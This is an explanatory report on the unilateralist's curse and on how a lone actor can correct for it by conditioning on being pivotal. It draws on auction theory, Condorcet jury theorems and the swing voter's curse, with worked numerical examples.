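# Conditioning on being pivotal: can one actor correct its own overoptimism about a risky step?

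## Why do well-meaning people acting alone go ahead too often?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take a risky step too often when any one member can take it alone and each member relies on their own estimate of its value. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), and showed that it occurs even when everyone wants only what is best for all. It arises in what they call a unilateralist situation, where each of several people, companies or governments can bring about an outcome that affects all of them, whatever the others want. One remedy they consider comes from auction theory and needs nobody else's cooperation. Before acting, a person assumes that their own choice will decide the outcome, and judges the step on that assumption.

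Suppose five scientists have each found the same result. Publishing it might help people develop defences against a disease, or it might help somebody build a weapon. Any of the five can publish it, and the others can't undo that. Beforehand, benefit and harm are equally likely and would be equally large. Each scientist looks into the question alone and forms a good or bad impression of publishing, which is right 75% of the time whether publishing would help or harm. They don't share their impressions, and their errors are independent.

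This simplifies a case imagined by Bostrom and colleagues, in which a team working on an HIV vaccine accidentally creates an airborne strain of the virus. Most of the team think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon it is widely known.

### What one scientist can work out alone

Each scientist's impression is a private signal: evidence about the result that the other four do not see. The 50% chance of benefit that everybody starts from is the prior probability, and the chance after taking the signal into account is the posterior probability. Bayes' rule gives the step from one to the other. Imagine 800 results of this kind, 400 beneficial and 400 harmful. A scientist who examined them all would form a good impression of 300 of the beneficial ones and, by mistake, of 100 of the harmful ones. Of her 400 good impressions,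 300 are right. In symbols,

posterior = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75.

The posterior equals the signal's accuracy only because the prior was even. If the prior chance of benefit were one in five, the same good impression would raise it to about 43%.

The five also have common values: they would all want the same outcome if they knew all the facts, so they can disagree only about what the result will do. Since harm and benefit are equal in size, each of them wants the result published if the chance of benefit is above 50%. Below, *n* is the number of actors (here 5), *p* is the chance that a signal is correct (75%), and *q* is the probability of benefit above which an actor wants the step taken (50%).

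A scientist with a good signal is therefore 75% confident that publishing is good, which is well above the bar, so publishing seems clearly right. A scientist with a bad signal is only 25% confident and keeps quiet. Under this naive rule, a scientist acts if and only if her own evidence indicates that the step is good. The rule would be fine for a scientist who was the only one able to publish. She would choose wrongly a quarter of the time, which is the best anyone can do with a single signal of that quality.

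### What happens when five people follow the rule

Suppose the result is harmful. It stays unpublished only if all five scientists receive a bad signal, which has a probability of 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In the other 76% of cases, at least one scientist gets a misleading good signal and publishes.

If the result is beneficial, it goes unpublished only if all five are wrong, which happens about once in a thousand times. So although its members judge good and bad results equally accurately, the group almost never misses a good result but publishes three quarters of the bad ones, because one person's mistake is enough to publish.

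More actors make it worse. The chance that at least one of *n* actors takes a harmful step under the naive rule is 1 − *p*ⁿ, which gives these values:

| Number of actors | Each right 75% of the time | Each right 84% of the time | Each right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 2 | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| 4 | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| 5 | 76% | 58% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 82% | 65% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 97% | 88% |

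A group of competent actors can still be likely to take a harmful step when each decides alone. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, describes ten hypothetical organisations that each judge a tricky intervention correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten avoid a harmful one is only about 35%. If careful outside criticism cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to about 74%, but at least one organisation would still go ahead about one time in four.

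The middle column comes from the model in the original paper. Bostrom and colleagues replace the good-or-bad signal with a numerical estimate of the step's value, which for each actor is the true value plus their own random error. When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero with a typical spread of 1), a single actor sees a positive value about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does so is almost exactly half. The highest of the four errors averages a little over 1, which is just enough to make a step worth −1 look worth taking. They also prove that this chance approaches certainty as actors are added, unless the size of the errors is limited and the step is too bad for any possible error to make it look good.

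### Why nobody has to be selfish or biased

All the actors in the model serve the common good. None of them goes ahead for fame or because they don't take the danger seriously. Their estimates of the step's value are as likely to be too low as too high.

If the five scientists assess 2,000 results, half harmful and half beneficial, they will form about 5,000 good impressions between them, 3,750 of beneficial results and 1,250 of harmful ones. Three in four of these impressions are right, as each scientist believes. But about 999 of the beneficial results and 763 of the harmful ones will be published, so roughly 43% of everything published does harm. This is higher than the share of wrong impressions because a beneficial result usually has three or four scientists in favour of it when one is enough to publish it, while a harmful result often has just one. Each scientist's own record can therefore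 fully justify their confidence even though almost half of the group's publications are harmful.

Selfishness and bias can make things worse, but *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, a working-paper version) distinguishes them from the curse in its notes. A self-interested actor may go ahead because the step benefits him and harms others, or because he overestimates his own benefit. An optimistic actor may go ahead wrongly even when he is the only one who can. Neither problem depends on the number of actors. A general bias towards caution doesn't make a group safe, because with enough actors someone's error will still be large enough to outweigh it, though for a moderate number the caution and the curse may roughly cancel.

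The closest analogy is the winner's curse in auctions. Several bidders each estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the winner overpays. In a unilateralist situation, anyone can act alone, so whether the step goes ahead depends on the highest estimate of its value. A mistake then harms everyone, not just the person who made it, even though that person was trying to act on the others' behalf. As the group grows, the average of many independent estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest gets further above it.

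The opposite error occurs when a step needs everyone's agreement. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group does too little. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse. They cite the veto held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, while allowing that some vetoes reflect national interest. This case will matter later because the best-developed theory of how to correct for the curse concerns juries that must agree unanimously.

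### Is the naive rule a mistake?

So far the naive rule looks bad for the group, but it might still be the best that each scientist can do alone. In a Nash equilibrium, each person follows a rule, and nobody gains by departing from theirs while the others stick to theirs. Armstrong's (2012) technical report, *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers actors who have identical preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and cannot communicate. It proves that the best rule for all of them to share is always a Nash equilibrium. So if the naive rule were the best shared rule for the five scientists, none of them could do better by abandoning it alone.

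One of the five scientists can improve the outcome by staying silent whatever her signal. If the other four follow the naive rule, her silence lowers the chance that a harmful result gets out from 76.3% to 68.4%, while the chance that a beneficial one gets out falls only from 99.9% to 99.6%. Because harm and benefit are equally likely and equally large, this makes everyone better off. If all five stayed silent, though, no beneficial result would ever appear, and the group would do worse than under the naive rule.

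The theorem about the curse holds on the condition that each actor follows their own judgment. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, which puts the scientists into a model of good and bad signals much like this one, emphasizes how much the result depends on that condition. People often repeat the conclusion without it, as though any group of well-meaning actors were bound to go wrong. Actors who thought through their situation would not follow the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues would agree, since they also call actors who follow it "naive".

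### How often the real world looks like this

The historical cases are suggestive but hard to classify. In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia for hunting and a touch of home, and their descendants became a national plague. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as one of the clearer examples. One man was enough to do it, and many others could have done the same. But the case shows the curse in the strict sense only if some of them considered introducing rabbits and decided against it, which the paper's account doesn't establish. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. This case fits the definition better, since about four governments probably knew the secret and had all kept it. But it is unclear whether publication was a mistake, and Bostrom and colleagues decline to say.

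Better evidence comes from the eight experiments in *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which had 1,518 participants in total. In these experiments, people who shared a goal but had different information usually imposed a risky outcome too often.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but questions how widely it applies, because many institutions already prevent the most optimistic person from having the final say. He argues that a chemist whose computer screening turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. An entrepreneur with an idea that most people think worthless is probably wrong, but it may still be good for society that she tries. The five scientists' error matters because no later stage would catch it.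 Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where disasters are rare and extreme, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is too new to be regulated.

However, a good deal of progress has come from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successes may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have offset an older and stronger habit of deferring to authority. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for extra caution depend on the setting. In a field where people already hold back too much, correcting for the curse alone would make things worse.

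### Three ways out

The paper's general advice is a "principle of conformity", under which someone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should lower their chance of acting alone enough that the group would no longer act too often if everyone did the same. The paper describes three ways to do this.

First, the five scientists could deliberate by pooling their evidence and reasoning, and they should if they can. But they may not know of each other, and talking takes time. When the step is releasing information, sharing the evidence may amount to taking that step. And people sometimes still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

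Another remedy is deference, summed up in the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Each scientist keeps their own opinion of the result but leaves the decision to a law, a custom, a majority vote or an agreed person. Even a rule that the tallest scientist decides would remove the group's tilt towards action, though people would be unlikely to accept it.

The remaining way, and the one this report examines, is rational self-correction. A bidder who understands the winner's curse knows that winning is a sign she has overestimated the item, so she estimates its value to her on the assumption that she has won, and bids that lower amount. A scientist deciding whether to publish can do the same. Her choice is pivotal when it changes the outcome given what everyone else does. If any one person can bring about publication, her choice is pivotal only when nobody else is going to publish. She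 therefore judges the result on the assumption that nobody else will publish it, and acts on that judgment. This pivotal correction doesn't require a meeting or authority over the others. She can make it without knowing who they are, although she will normally need some idea of how many there are.

Bostrom and colleagues show that the method works in their model and calculate how much higher the bar for action should be. But they doubt that people can use it, and judge the full calculation "typically infeasible", because people only approximate the model's ideal reasoners and seldom have a numerical estimate of a real step's value to adjust. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful, citing evidence that jurors and bidding firms sometimes behave as though they had done the reasoning. Both sides agree that an ideal scientist would treat the thought that nobody else is going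 to publish as evidence against publishing.

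## What does it tell you that your choice is the deciding one?

One of the five scientists has formed a good impression of the result and is 75% confident that publishing would help. She doesn't know what the other four think, and she can't ask them. Either at least one of them will publish or none will. To decide whether to publish, she can work out what her choice changes in each case.

### Why only one case counts

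Count a beneficial publication as +1, a harmful one as −1, and no publication as 0. Call it case A if nobody else publishes and case B if somebody else does. Given her good signal, her expected payoffs are

publish = P(A) × (value of publication in A) + P(B) × (value of publication in B)

stay silent = P(A) × 0 + P(B) × (value of publication in B)

The B terms are identical, because if a colleague publishes, the result is out whatever she does. Subtracting the second line from the first removes them:

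publish − stay silent = P(A) × (value of publication in A)

A probability can't be negative, so the sign of the difference depends only on whether publication would be good in case A. She should publish if it would be good supposing nobody else will, and otherwise stay silent. Her opinion of publication in case B doesn't affect the decision, even if B is much more likely.

It is B here, if the other four follow the naive rule. The chance that at least one of them publishes is then about 92%. Her expected payoff from publishing is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Under the naive rule, she compares that with zero, which would be correct only if her silence kept the result secret. If she stays silent, the expected payoff is about 0.58, because a colleague will probably publish anyway and will usually be right to. Publishing therefore lowers the group's expected payoff by about 0.08.

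Armstrong's technical report contains a more general version of this step. Each actor has some probability of doing nothing, and the probability that nobody acts is the product of these probabilities. One actor's choice therefore affects the outcome in proportion to the chance that nobody else acts. This holds for any number of possible signals and any sizes of benefit and harm. Game theorists use the same step for juries. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 3*, points out that if a conviction needs every juror's vote and another juror votes to acquit, a juror's own vote has no effect on anyone's payoff.

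The cancellation relies on two assumptions. The outcome must depend only on whether at least one person acts, so that a second publication adds no further harm or benefit. The chance that somebody else acts must also be the same in both lines. This second assumption could fail if the scientists think so alike that one's decision to publish is a sign that the others will too. In a footnote, *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* acknowledges that the reasoning may need qualifying in some cases of this kind, where several people's actions make a difference together but not individually. Game theorists ordinarily hold the others' strategies fixed when evaluating one person's choice, and the terms then cancel.

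### From 75% to 4%

We still need to work out how good publication would be in case A. If the other four follow the naive rule, they all stay silent only when all four have bad signals.

Suppose the scientist judges 1,024 results to be beneficial, and is right about 768 of them and wrong about 256. Her choice is pivotal when none of her four colleagues would publish. All four misjudge a beneficial result one time in 256, or 3 of the 768. All four correctly judge a harmful result 81 times in 256, or 81 of the 256. So her choice is pivotal for 84 results, of which only 3 are beneficial, and her chance of being right when she is pivotal is about 4%.

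Her good impressions are still right three quarters of the time, but 765 of the 768 beneficial results would be published without her. If she publishes whenever she has a good impression, she adds 3 beneficial publications and 81 harmful ones.

There is a quicker way to get the same figure. A good signal multiplies the odds of benefit by three, and a bad signal divides them by three. In the pivotal case there is one good signal, hers, and four bad ones. Hers cancels one of the four, and the remaining three take the odds from even to 1 in favour against 27. The chance of benefit is 1/(1 + 3³), which is 1 in 28. For *n* actors whose signals are each correct with probability *p*, and an even prior, the general formula is

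chance of benefit = 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^(n−2))

The exponent is *n* − 2 because there are *n* − 1 other actors and her own signal cancels one of them. The formula comes from *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, which applies the mathematics of jury voting to the scientists' problem. With three or more actors, the result is always below 50%. Here are some values for an actor with a good signal who supposes that nobody else will act:

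| Number of actors | Signals right 60% of the time | Signals right 75% of the time | Signals right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 1 in 43 million |

The correction is larger when the actors are better judges. A scientist in a highly competent field makes fewer mistakes, but when four excellent judges would all stay silent and she wouldn't, the mistake is very probably hers. To outweigh four colleagues who are each right 75% of the time, her signal would have to be right almost 99% of the time.

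Whether a low chance of benefit is a reason to stay silent depends on the actor's bar, *q*, which should reflect the stakes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* includes a case with three actors whose signals are right 60% of the time, and who want a paper published if there is more than a 10% chance that it would help. By the formula above, supposing that she is pivotal lowers an actor's confidence from 60% to 40%. That is still far above 10%, so she should go ahead.

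The same reasoning gives the opposite result when every actor has a veto. Suppose publication needs all five scientists to agree, and one of them has a bad signal. Her veto is pivotal only if the other four would all consent. If they vote according to their signals, that means there are four good signals and one bad one, so the chance of benefit is 27 in 28 and she should consent. Armstrong argues more generally, in his reply to the original paper, that actors who can start a project alone should lower their estimate of its benefit, and actors who can block one should raise it.

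These figures assume that the others follow the naive rule. If they are also being more cautious than that, their inaction is weaker evidence against the step, and the right amount of caution depends on what all five do.

### Isn't she inventing evidence?

It's natural to object that nobody has told the scientist anything about her colleagues' opinions. Given her own good signal, each colleague has a 62.5% chance of having one too, and the chance that all four have bad signals is only about 8%. Why should she act as though they all do?

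The scientist doesn't have to believe that her choice is the deciding one. Someone choosing a fire extinguisher thinks about how it would perform in a fire, even though they never expect to have one, because the choice of model makes no difference otherwise. Similarly, the scientist should still be 75% confident that the result is beneficial, but she should decide whether to publish by thinking about the cases in which publishing would change something.

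If she still doubts that the evidence is real, she can imagine leaving a lawyer a sealed instruction to publish her paper only if none of her colleagues is going to publish. Apart from the delay, this has the same effect as publishing now. If a colleague publishes, the result is out either way, and if none does, her paper goes out. But the lawyer would act on the instruction only if the other four had all decided against publishing, and a result with one good signal and four bad ones is harmful 27 times out of 28. She would want to cancel the instruction, and she can work this out today without seeing anybody's opinion. Publishing now changes the outcome only in that same situation, so she has the same reason not to do it.

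The example works because she can assume that the other four have the result and have considered publishing it. If she actually observes that the others haven't published, there may be other reasons, such as their not having the result.

A low probability of being pivotal shrinks the expected difference between publishing and staying silent, but it can't change the sign because it multiplies the whole difference. The argument for silence therefore still holds. With five scientists, the expected loss from publishing on a good signal is about 0.08, on a scale where a harmful publication counts as a loss of 1. With ten, the scientist is pivotal less than 2% of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.02. I expect this makes the reasoning fragile in practice for a scientist with anything else to gain from publishing, such as credit for being first. She gets the credit whether or not she is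 pivotal, so even a small reward could outweigh the expected loss.

In Section 3.2 of the original paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider a result about disagreement before they introduce the pivotal correction. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners who start from the same prior can't disagree once their opinions are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. If the five scientists were ideal reasoners and announced their probabilities to each other, they would end up with the same one, and the most optimistic member would no longer decide. But they would have to learn each other's honest opinions, which can be as difficult as sharing the evidence itself. Bostrom and colleagues also regard the assumption of identical priors as problematic, so they turn to the method from auctions, which needs no communication.

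### How bidders make the same correction

Not every auction has a winner's curse. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. How much you would enjoy the dinner is a private value, meaning it doesn't depend on how much others would enjoy it. So you haven't made a mistake if you win because everybody else thinks the celebrity is dull.

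Mineral rights are different because the amount of ore or oil in the ground is the same for every bidder. Robert Wilson, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics with Paul Milgrom, showed why rational bidders for such things bid below their own best estimate. According to the Nobel committee, they are worried about the winner's curse (quoted in Social Science Space, *Auction Theorists Win 2020 Economics Nobel*, 2020).

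Suppose five companies are bidding for an oil field. Each company's estimate is the true value plus a random error, with a typical size of $1 million, and they have no other information about what the field is worth. One company estimates $10 million. Based on that estimate alone, $10 million is its best guess. But if it wins against bidders who use the same method, its estimate was the highest of the five, and the highest of five such errors averages about $1.16 million. It should then expect the field to be worth about $8.84 million. Economists call basing a bid on this lower figure bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues describe the lower figure as the rational bid, although a company that has to pay its own bid would go lower still to make a profit.

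The company hasn't seen the other estimates when it bids, and it may well lose. It still supposes that it has won when choosing its bid, since the bid costs it money only if it wins. The scientist likewise supposes that she is pivotal.

The parallel depends on the scientists having common values. If one of them cared less about biological weapons than the others, her colleagues' silence would partly reflect their different priorities, and she would learn less from it about the result's effects. Milgrom's more general theory of auctions allows for bidders whose values are partly common and partly private, and most real disagreements about a risky step probably involve a similar mix.

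### Having the highest estimate and being the only one to act

Bostrom and colleagues apply bid shading to a unilateralist situation by telling each actor to estimate the step's value supposing that their own estimate is the highest. A few lines later, they add the supposition that everybody else thinks the step should not be taken. The difference matters because an actor can have the highest estimate even when others also favor the step.

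Suppose each of the five scientists estimates the result's value and publishes if her estimate is above zero. If their estimates are 2.0, 1.6, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the first scientist has the highest estimate but isn't pivotal, since the other four would publish too. If the estimates are 2.0, −0.1, −0.4, −0.9 and −1.3, she still has the highest estimate, but now she is pivotal because no one else would publish. The second list suggests a much lower value for the result than the first.

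In the paper's model, true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors. A scientist with an estimate of 2 should then expect a true value of 1, because most results are worth less than 2. If she supposes only that hers is the highest of five estimates, she should expect about 0.6, which would still justify publishing. If she supposes that none of the other four scientists has an estimate above zero, she should expect about −0.3, which would not. She should make the second supposition, because having the highest estimate makes no difference to the outcome if somebody with a lower one would publish anyway. The first supposition is right for a bidder in a single-item auction, where the highest bid alone decides who gets the item.

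The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues describes the correct event in words, but its formula for the chance of being the deciding actor gives the probability of having the highest of *N* estimates. That probability is always 1 in *N*, because somebody has to be highest however good or bad the step is. You therefore learn nothing about the step from knowing only that you are the most optimistic, and not how optimistic you are. The error doesn't affect the paper's bar for action, which is calculated from the chance that at least one actor's estimate exceeds it.

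For an actor whose estimate is exactly at a bar that everyone shares, "everybody else's estimate is below mine" and "everybody else's estimate is below the bar" are the same event. The analogy with auctions therefore gives the right answer about where a shared bar should be, even though it misleads an actor whose estimate is well above a bar that is too low.

When anyone could take a step at any time, each actor must also decide when to act. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the reasoning to campaigners deciding when to start a political movement for the rights of AI systems. A campaigner who starts one this year, when nobody else would have done so for another ten years, has probably moved too soon. If others were about to start one anyway, her choice changes the date only a little, and being pivotal is weaker evidence that she is acting too soon. So conditioning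 on being the one who triggers the movement lowers the expected value of early dates more than that of later ones. If the campaigners differ in reliability, the one who acts alone is more likely to be one of the less reliable, who may also carry out the plan badly.

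## Why do rational voters sometimes set aside their own evidence?

Suppose the five scientists decide by majority vote, publishing a result only if at least three of them want to. If each votes according to her own impression, the group decides correctly about 90% of the time, whether the result is harmful or beneficial. When any one of them could publish alone, they released 76% of harmful results. A single scientist deciding for everybody is right 75% of the time, while a majority vote is right 84% of the time with three voters and over 99% with 21.

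The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that, under certain conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows. Laslier and Weibull (2006) give a modern statement of his jury theorem in *Commitee decisions*. There are two possible states of the world, such as guilt and innocence, and one right decision in each. Every voter has a private signal that is more likely to be right than wrong in either state, and the voters' errors are independent. If everyone votes as their signal points and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong decision falls towards zero as voters are added. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, such results form the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions because many people take part.

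Condorcet assumed, without saying so, that people vote informatively, meaning they always follow their private signal. This seems harmless, because all the voters want the same thing and have no reason to mislead each other. Game theorists distinguish this from sincere voting, which means choosing whichever option looks better on your own evidence alone. Informative and sincere voting differ if the prior is so lopsided that one signal can't outweigh it, but they are the same in the jury example below.

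### A juror who should vote against her signal

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone is not always rational, even when all voters have the same goal. If the others vote sincerely, one voter can sometimes improve the group's decision by ignoring her own evidence, and in those cases sincere voting is not a Nash equilibrium.

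Three jurors are deciding by majority vote whether to convict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and a wrongful conviction is as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Each juror forms a private impression, which points to guilt for 90% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones.

Imagine 1,000 guilty and 1,000 innocent defendants. A juror would get a guilty signal about 900 of the guilty defendants and 400 of the innocent ones, so on her own evidence a defendant with a guilty signal is 69% likely to be guilty. But her vote changes the verdict only if the other two jurors disagree. If they each vote according to their own signal, they split on 18% of guilty defendants and 48% of innocent ones. That leaves 162 guilty and 192 innocent defendants for whom she has both a guilty signal and the deciding vote. In those cases the chance of guilt is about 46%, so she should vote to acquit.

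With an innocent signal she would vote to acquit anyway, so her best plan is to vote to acquit whatever her signal. This also makes the jury more accurate. If all three jurors follow their signals, the jury convicts 97% of the guilty and acquits 65% of the innocent, so it is right 81% of the time. If one juror always votes to acquit, it convicts 81% of the guilty and acquits 84% of the innocent, so it is right 82.5% of the time. The other two jurors should keep following their signals, because if all three always voted to acquit, the jury would be right only half the time.

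A split between the other two is evidence because guilty and innocent signals are not equally strong. A guilty signal multiplies the odds of guilt by 2.25 (90% divided by 40%), while an innocent signal divides them by 6 (60% divided by 10%). Two guilty signals and one innocent signal therefore leave the odds slightly in favor of innocence. Majority rule convicts on that evidence, so the juror who votes to acquit compensates for a rule that convicts too easily.

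The effect is stronger in a larger jury because each additional pair of opposed signals pushes the odds further towards innocence. If a juror has a guilty signal and the other jurors are evenly split, the chance of guilt is 24% in a jury of five and under 2% in a jury of eleven. Laslier and Weibull describe the evidence from a tie among many voters as "drenching" the voter's own signal.

If the signals were equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants, opposed signals would cancel. A juror would learn nothing from a tie and could vote according to her signal. The five scientists are in this position when they vote by majority, because their impressions are right 75% of the time either way. But Acharya and Meirowitz (2014), in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, describe such cases as a knife edge, because in Austen-Smith and Banks's model sincere voting remains an equilibrium in large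 electorates only if the accuracies match exactly.

Changing the voting rule can also fix the problem. Laslier and Weibull show that if the voters are similar enough in their values and prior beliefs, informative voting is an equilibrium under whatever voting rule is best for the group. In the three-juror example, the best rule requires all three votes to convict. The jury is then right 83% of the time, and each juror should follow her signal.

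The scientists' original problem has the same kind of mismatch, but much worse. Publication is a good idea only if at least three of the five have good signals, yet one good signal is enough to cause it. That is why supposing that she is pivotal lowered a scientist's estimate from 75% to 4%, while it lowers the juror's only from 69% to 46%.

The correction disappears if a voter's chance of being pivotal doesn't depend on what the others know. Laslier and Weibull consider a committee that draws one ballot at random and follows it. A member's vote then matters only if it is the one drawn, which is equally likely whether or not the others agree with her. So she learns nothing by supposing that her vote counts, and she should vote sincerely whatever the others do.

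### Why an uninformed voter might stay out of it

In the 1994 Illinois elections, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only about 2.1 million voted on a proposed state constitutional amendment. The trouble of getting to the polls can't explain the gap, because the people who skipped the amendment were already there. Fatigue can't explain it either, because Illinois prints constitutional proposals at the top of the ballot.

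*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) offers an explanation based on the winner's curse. A swing voter is someone whose vote determines the outcome. The paper shows that a poorly informed voter may strictly prefer to abstain even though voting is free and she thinks one option is better than the other.

The smallest case has two voters who want the same outcome. One knows whether option A or option B is better. The other knows only that A is better with probability 80%. A coin toss breaks ties. If the uninformed voter votes for A and A is better, A wins, as it would have without her vote. If B is better, the votes tie and the coin picks A half the time, so voting for A gives the wrong result 10% of the time. Voting for B gives the wrong result 40% of the time. If she abstains, the informed voter decides alone and the better option always wins.

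Her vote for A can change the result only when B is better, so she should abstain unless she is certain that A is better.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's full model, nobody knows exactly how many voters there are. Some voters are partisans, who each favor one candidate regardless of which is better. The rest are independents, who want the better candidate to win, and each has some chance of knowing for certain who that is. Partisans and informed independents have an obvious best vote, so only the uninformed independents face a difficult choice.

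Uninformed voters can do better by abstaining than by all voting for the candidate they think is more likely to be better. Suppose there are no partisans, at least one voter is informed, and everyone else is 90% sure that the status quo is better than the alternative. If all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, their votes can be pivotal only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only an informed voter would do that, so the alternative must be better, and each uninformed voter should switch to it. But if they all switched, each would want to switch back. If they abstain instead, the informed voters decide the election.

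The general result is that an uninformed independent strictly prefers to abstain if, after allowing for when her vote would matter, she finds the two candidates equally attractive. Informed voters always choose the better candidate, so the worse one is more likely to be trailing by a single vote. An extra uninformed vote is then more likely to rescue the worse candidate than the better one. Fey and Kim's (2000) comment on *The Swing Voter's Curse* corrected an error in the published proof, so the result stands.

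### Canceling out the partisans

Partisans give uninformed voters a reason to vote rather than abstain. Feddersen and Pesendorfer illustrate this with a large electorate in which 36% of voters always support candidate 0, 28% always support candidate 1 and 36% are independents, one in ten of whom knows which candidate is better. Candidate 1 starts 8 points behind because of partisanship alone. In equilibrium, about a quarter of the uninformed independents vote for candidate 1, which closes the gap, and the rest, about 24% of the electorate, abstain. The informed independents, who are fewer than 4% of the electorate, then decide the election by a margin of about 5% of the votes cast.

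In a large electorate, the uninformed do this whichever candidate they think is probably better. If they instead voted on a prior belief that favored candidate 0, he would get more than two thirds of the vote even when candidate 1 was better. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that with strategic voting, a large election almost always elects the candidate who would win if everybody knew the facts. Condorcet's optimistic conclusion can therefore hold when voters reason strategically, though for a different reason than he gave. In a small electorate, a strong enough prior can outweigh anything a voter learns from supposing she is pivotal.

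The figures illustrate the model but do not test it. The explanation fits the fact that better-educated people vote more, but so do other explanations, such as that they care more about politics.

The result also depends heavily on common values. *The Swing Voter's Curse with Adversarial Preferences* (Kim and Fey, 2005) adds independents who want the worse candidate to win, like people who vote in the other party's primary for its least qualified contender. Uninformed voters in the larger group of independents still face the curse, but those in the smaller group do better by voting, because the informed voters as a whole tend to vote against what they want. Even large elections can then go wrong, and in some equilibria up to two thirds of the electorate is dissatisfied with the winner.

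### What if everyone knows a little?

Few real voters are either certain or completely ignorant. In McMurray's *Aggregating Information by Voting* (2013), every citizen has an opinion about which of two policies is better, and a level of expertise, which is the chance, from 50% to 100%, that this opinion is right. Each citizen knows her own expertise and how expertise is distributed among the others. In equilibrium, citizens whose expertise is above some threshold vote for the policy they favor, and the rest abstain, even though they have opinions too.

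The threshold comes from the same asymmetry. Voters are right more often than wrong, so an extra vote for the worse policy is more likely to be pivotal than one for the better policy. Suppose expertise is spread evenly between 50% and 100% and the electorate is very large. A mistaken vote is then about 2.4 times as likely to be pivotal as a correct one. A citizen's vote therefore does more good than harm on average only if she is right at least 2.4 times as often as she is wrong, or at least 71% of the time. About 59% of citizens meet this threshold, including some whose expertise is below the average of 75%.

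McMurray shows that citizens vote if their accuracy is above a threshold, which rises as the electorate grows but levels off below 100%. Some imperfectly informed citizens therefore vote even in a very large electorate, although they can expect huge numbers of better-informed people to vote too. A citizen's vote is pivotal only when the count is almost even, which means that a surprising number of the experts are wrong. Chance also moves the totals in a large election so much that the difference between a one-vote lead and a one-vote deficit is only weak evidence. If even the best expert is right only 51% of the time, the threshold is about 50.3% and 56% of citizens vote.

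McMurray also proves that the equilibrium level of participation is the best one for the electorate. Forcing everyone to vote would add the abstainers' information, but it would give their opinions the same weight as better ones. A voter who finds pivotal reasoning unnatural can therefore reach the same answer by working out who ought to vote for the good of all, then doing what she would recommend to someone with her expertise. The scientists could do something similar, since Armstrong proved that the best rule for all of them to share is also an equilibrium.

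### When sincere voting comes back

Many political scientists doubt that people in large elections vote against their own evidence. *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) shows that voters may not need to. When the model includes some voters who have no evidence for either option, sincere voting, in which people follow their own evidence, is again an equilibrium in large electorates. The expected number of these voters can be arbitrarily small, but the actual number must be uncertain.

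The reason is that a tie could now mean either that the voters were informed and their signals happened to balance, or that most of them had no idea and voted more or less at random. Say the jury with the 90% and 40% signals has 1,001 people, and there is a 1% chance that the other 1,000 all know nothing and toss fair coins. If the defendant is innocent, about 400 of 1,000 informed jurors should get a guilty signal, so they would almost never split 500 to 500. If the defendant is guilty, a tie is even less likely. Even allowing for the 1% chance, a tie is over seven million times more likely to come from coin tossers than from informed jurors. The last juror therefore learns almost nothing about the defendant by supposing that she is pivotal, and she should rely on her own guilty signal, which puts the chance of guilt at 69%.

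This simplifies the argument in the 2014 working paper. There, the additional voters don't care which option wins, and it is enough that they might make up more than half of the electorate. But their votes must split in just the right proportion to offset any evidence that remains in a tie. Since they are indifferent, they are willing to vote that way but have no reason to prefer it. The paper therefore shows that a sincere equilibrium exists, and leaves open whether voters would reach it.

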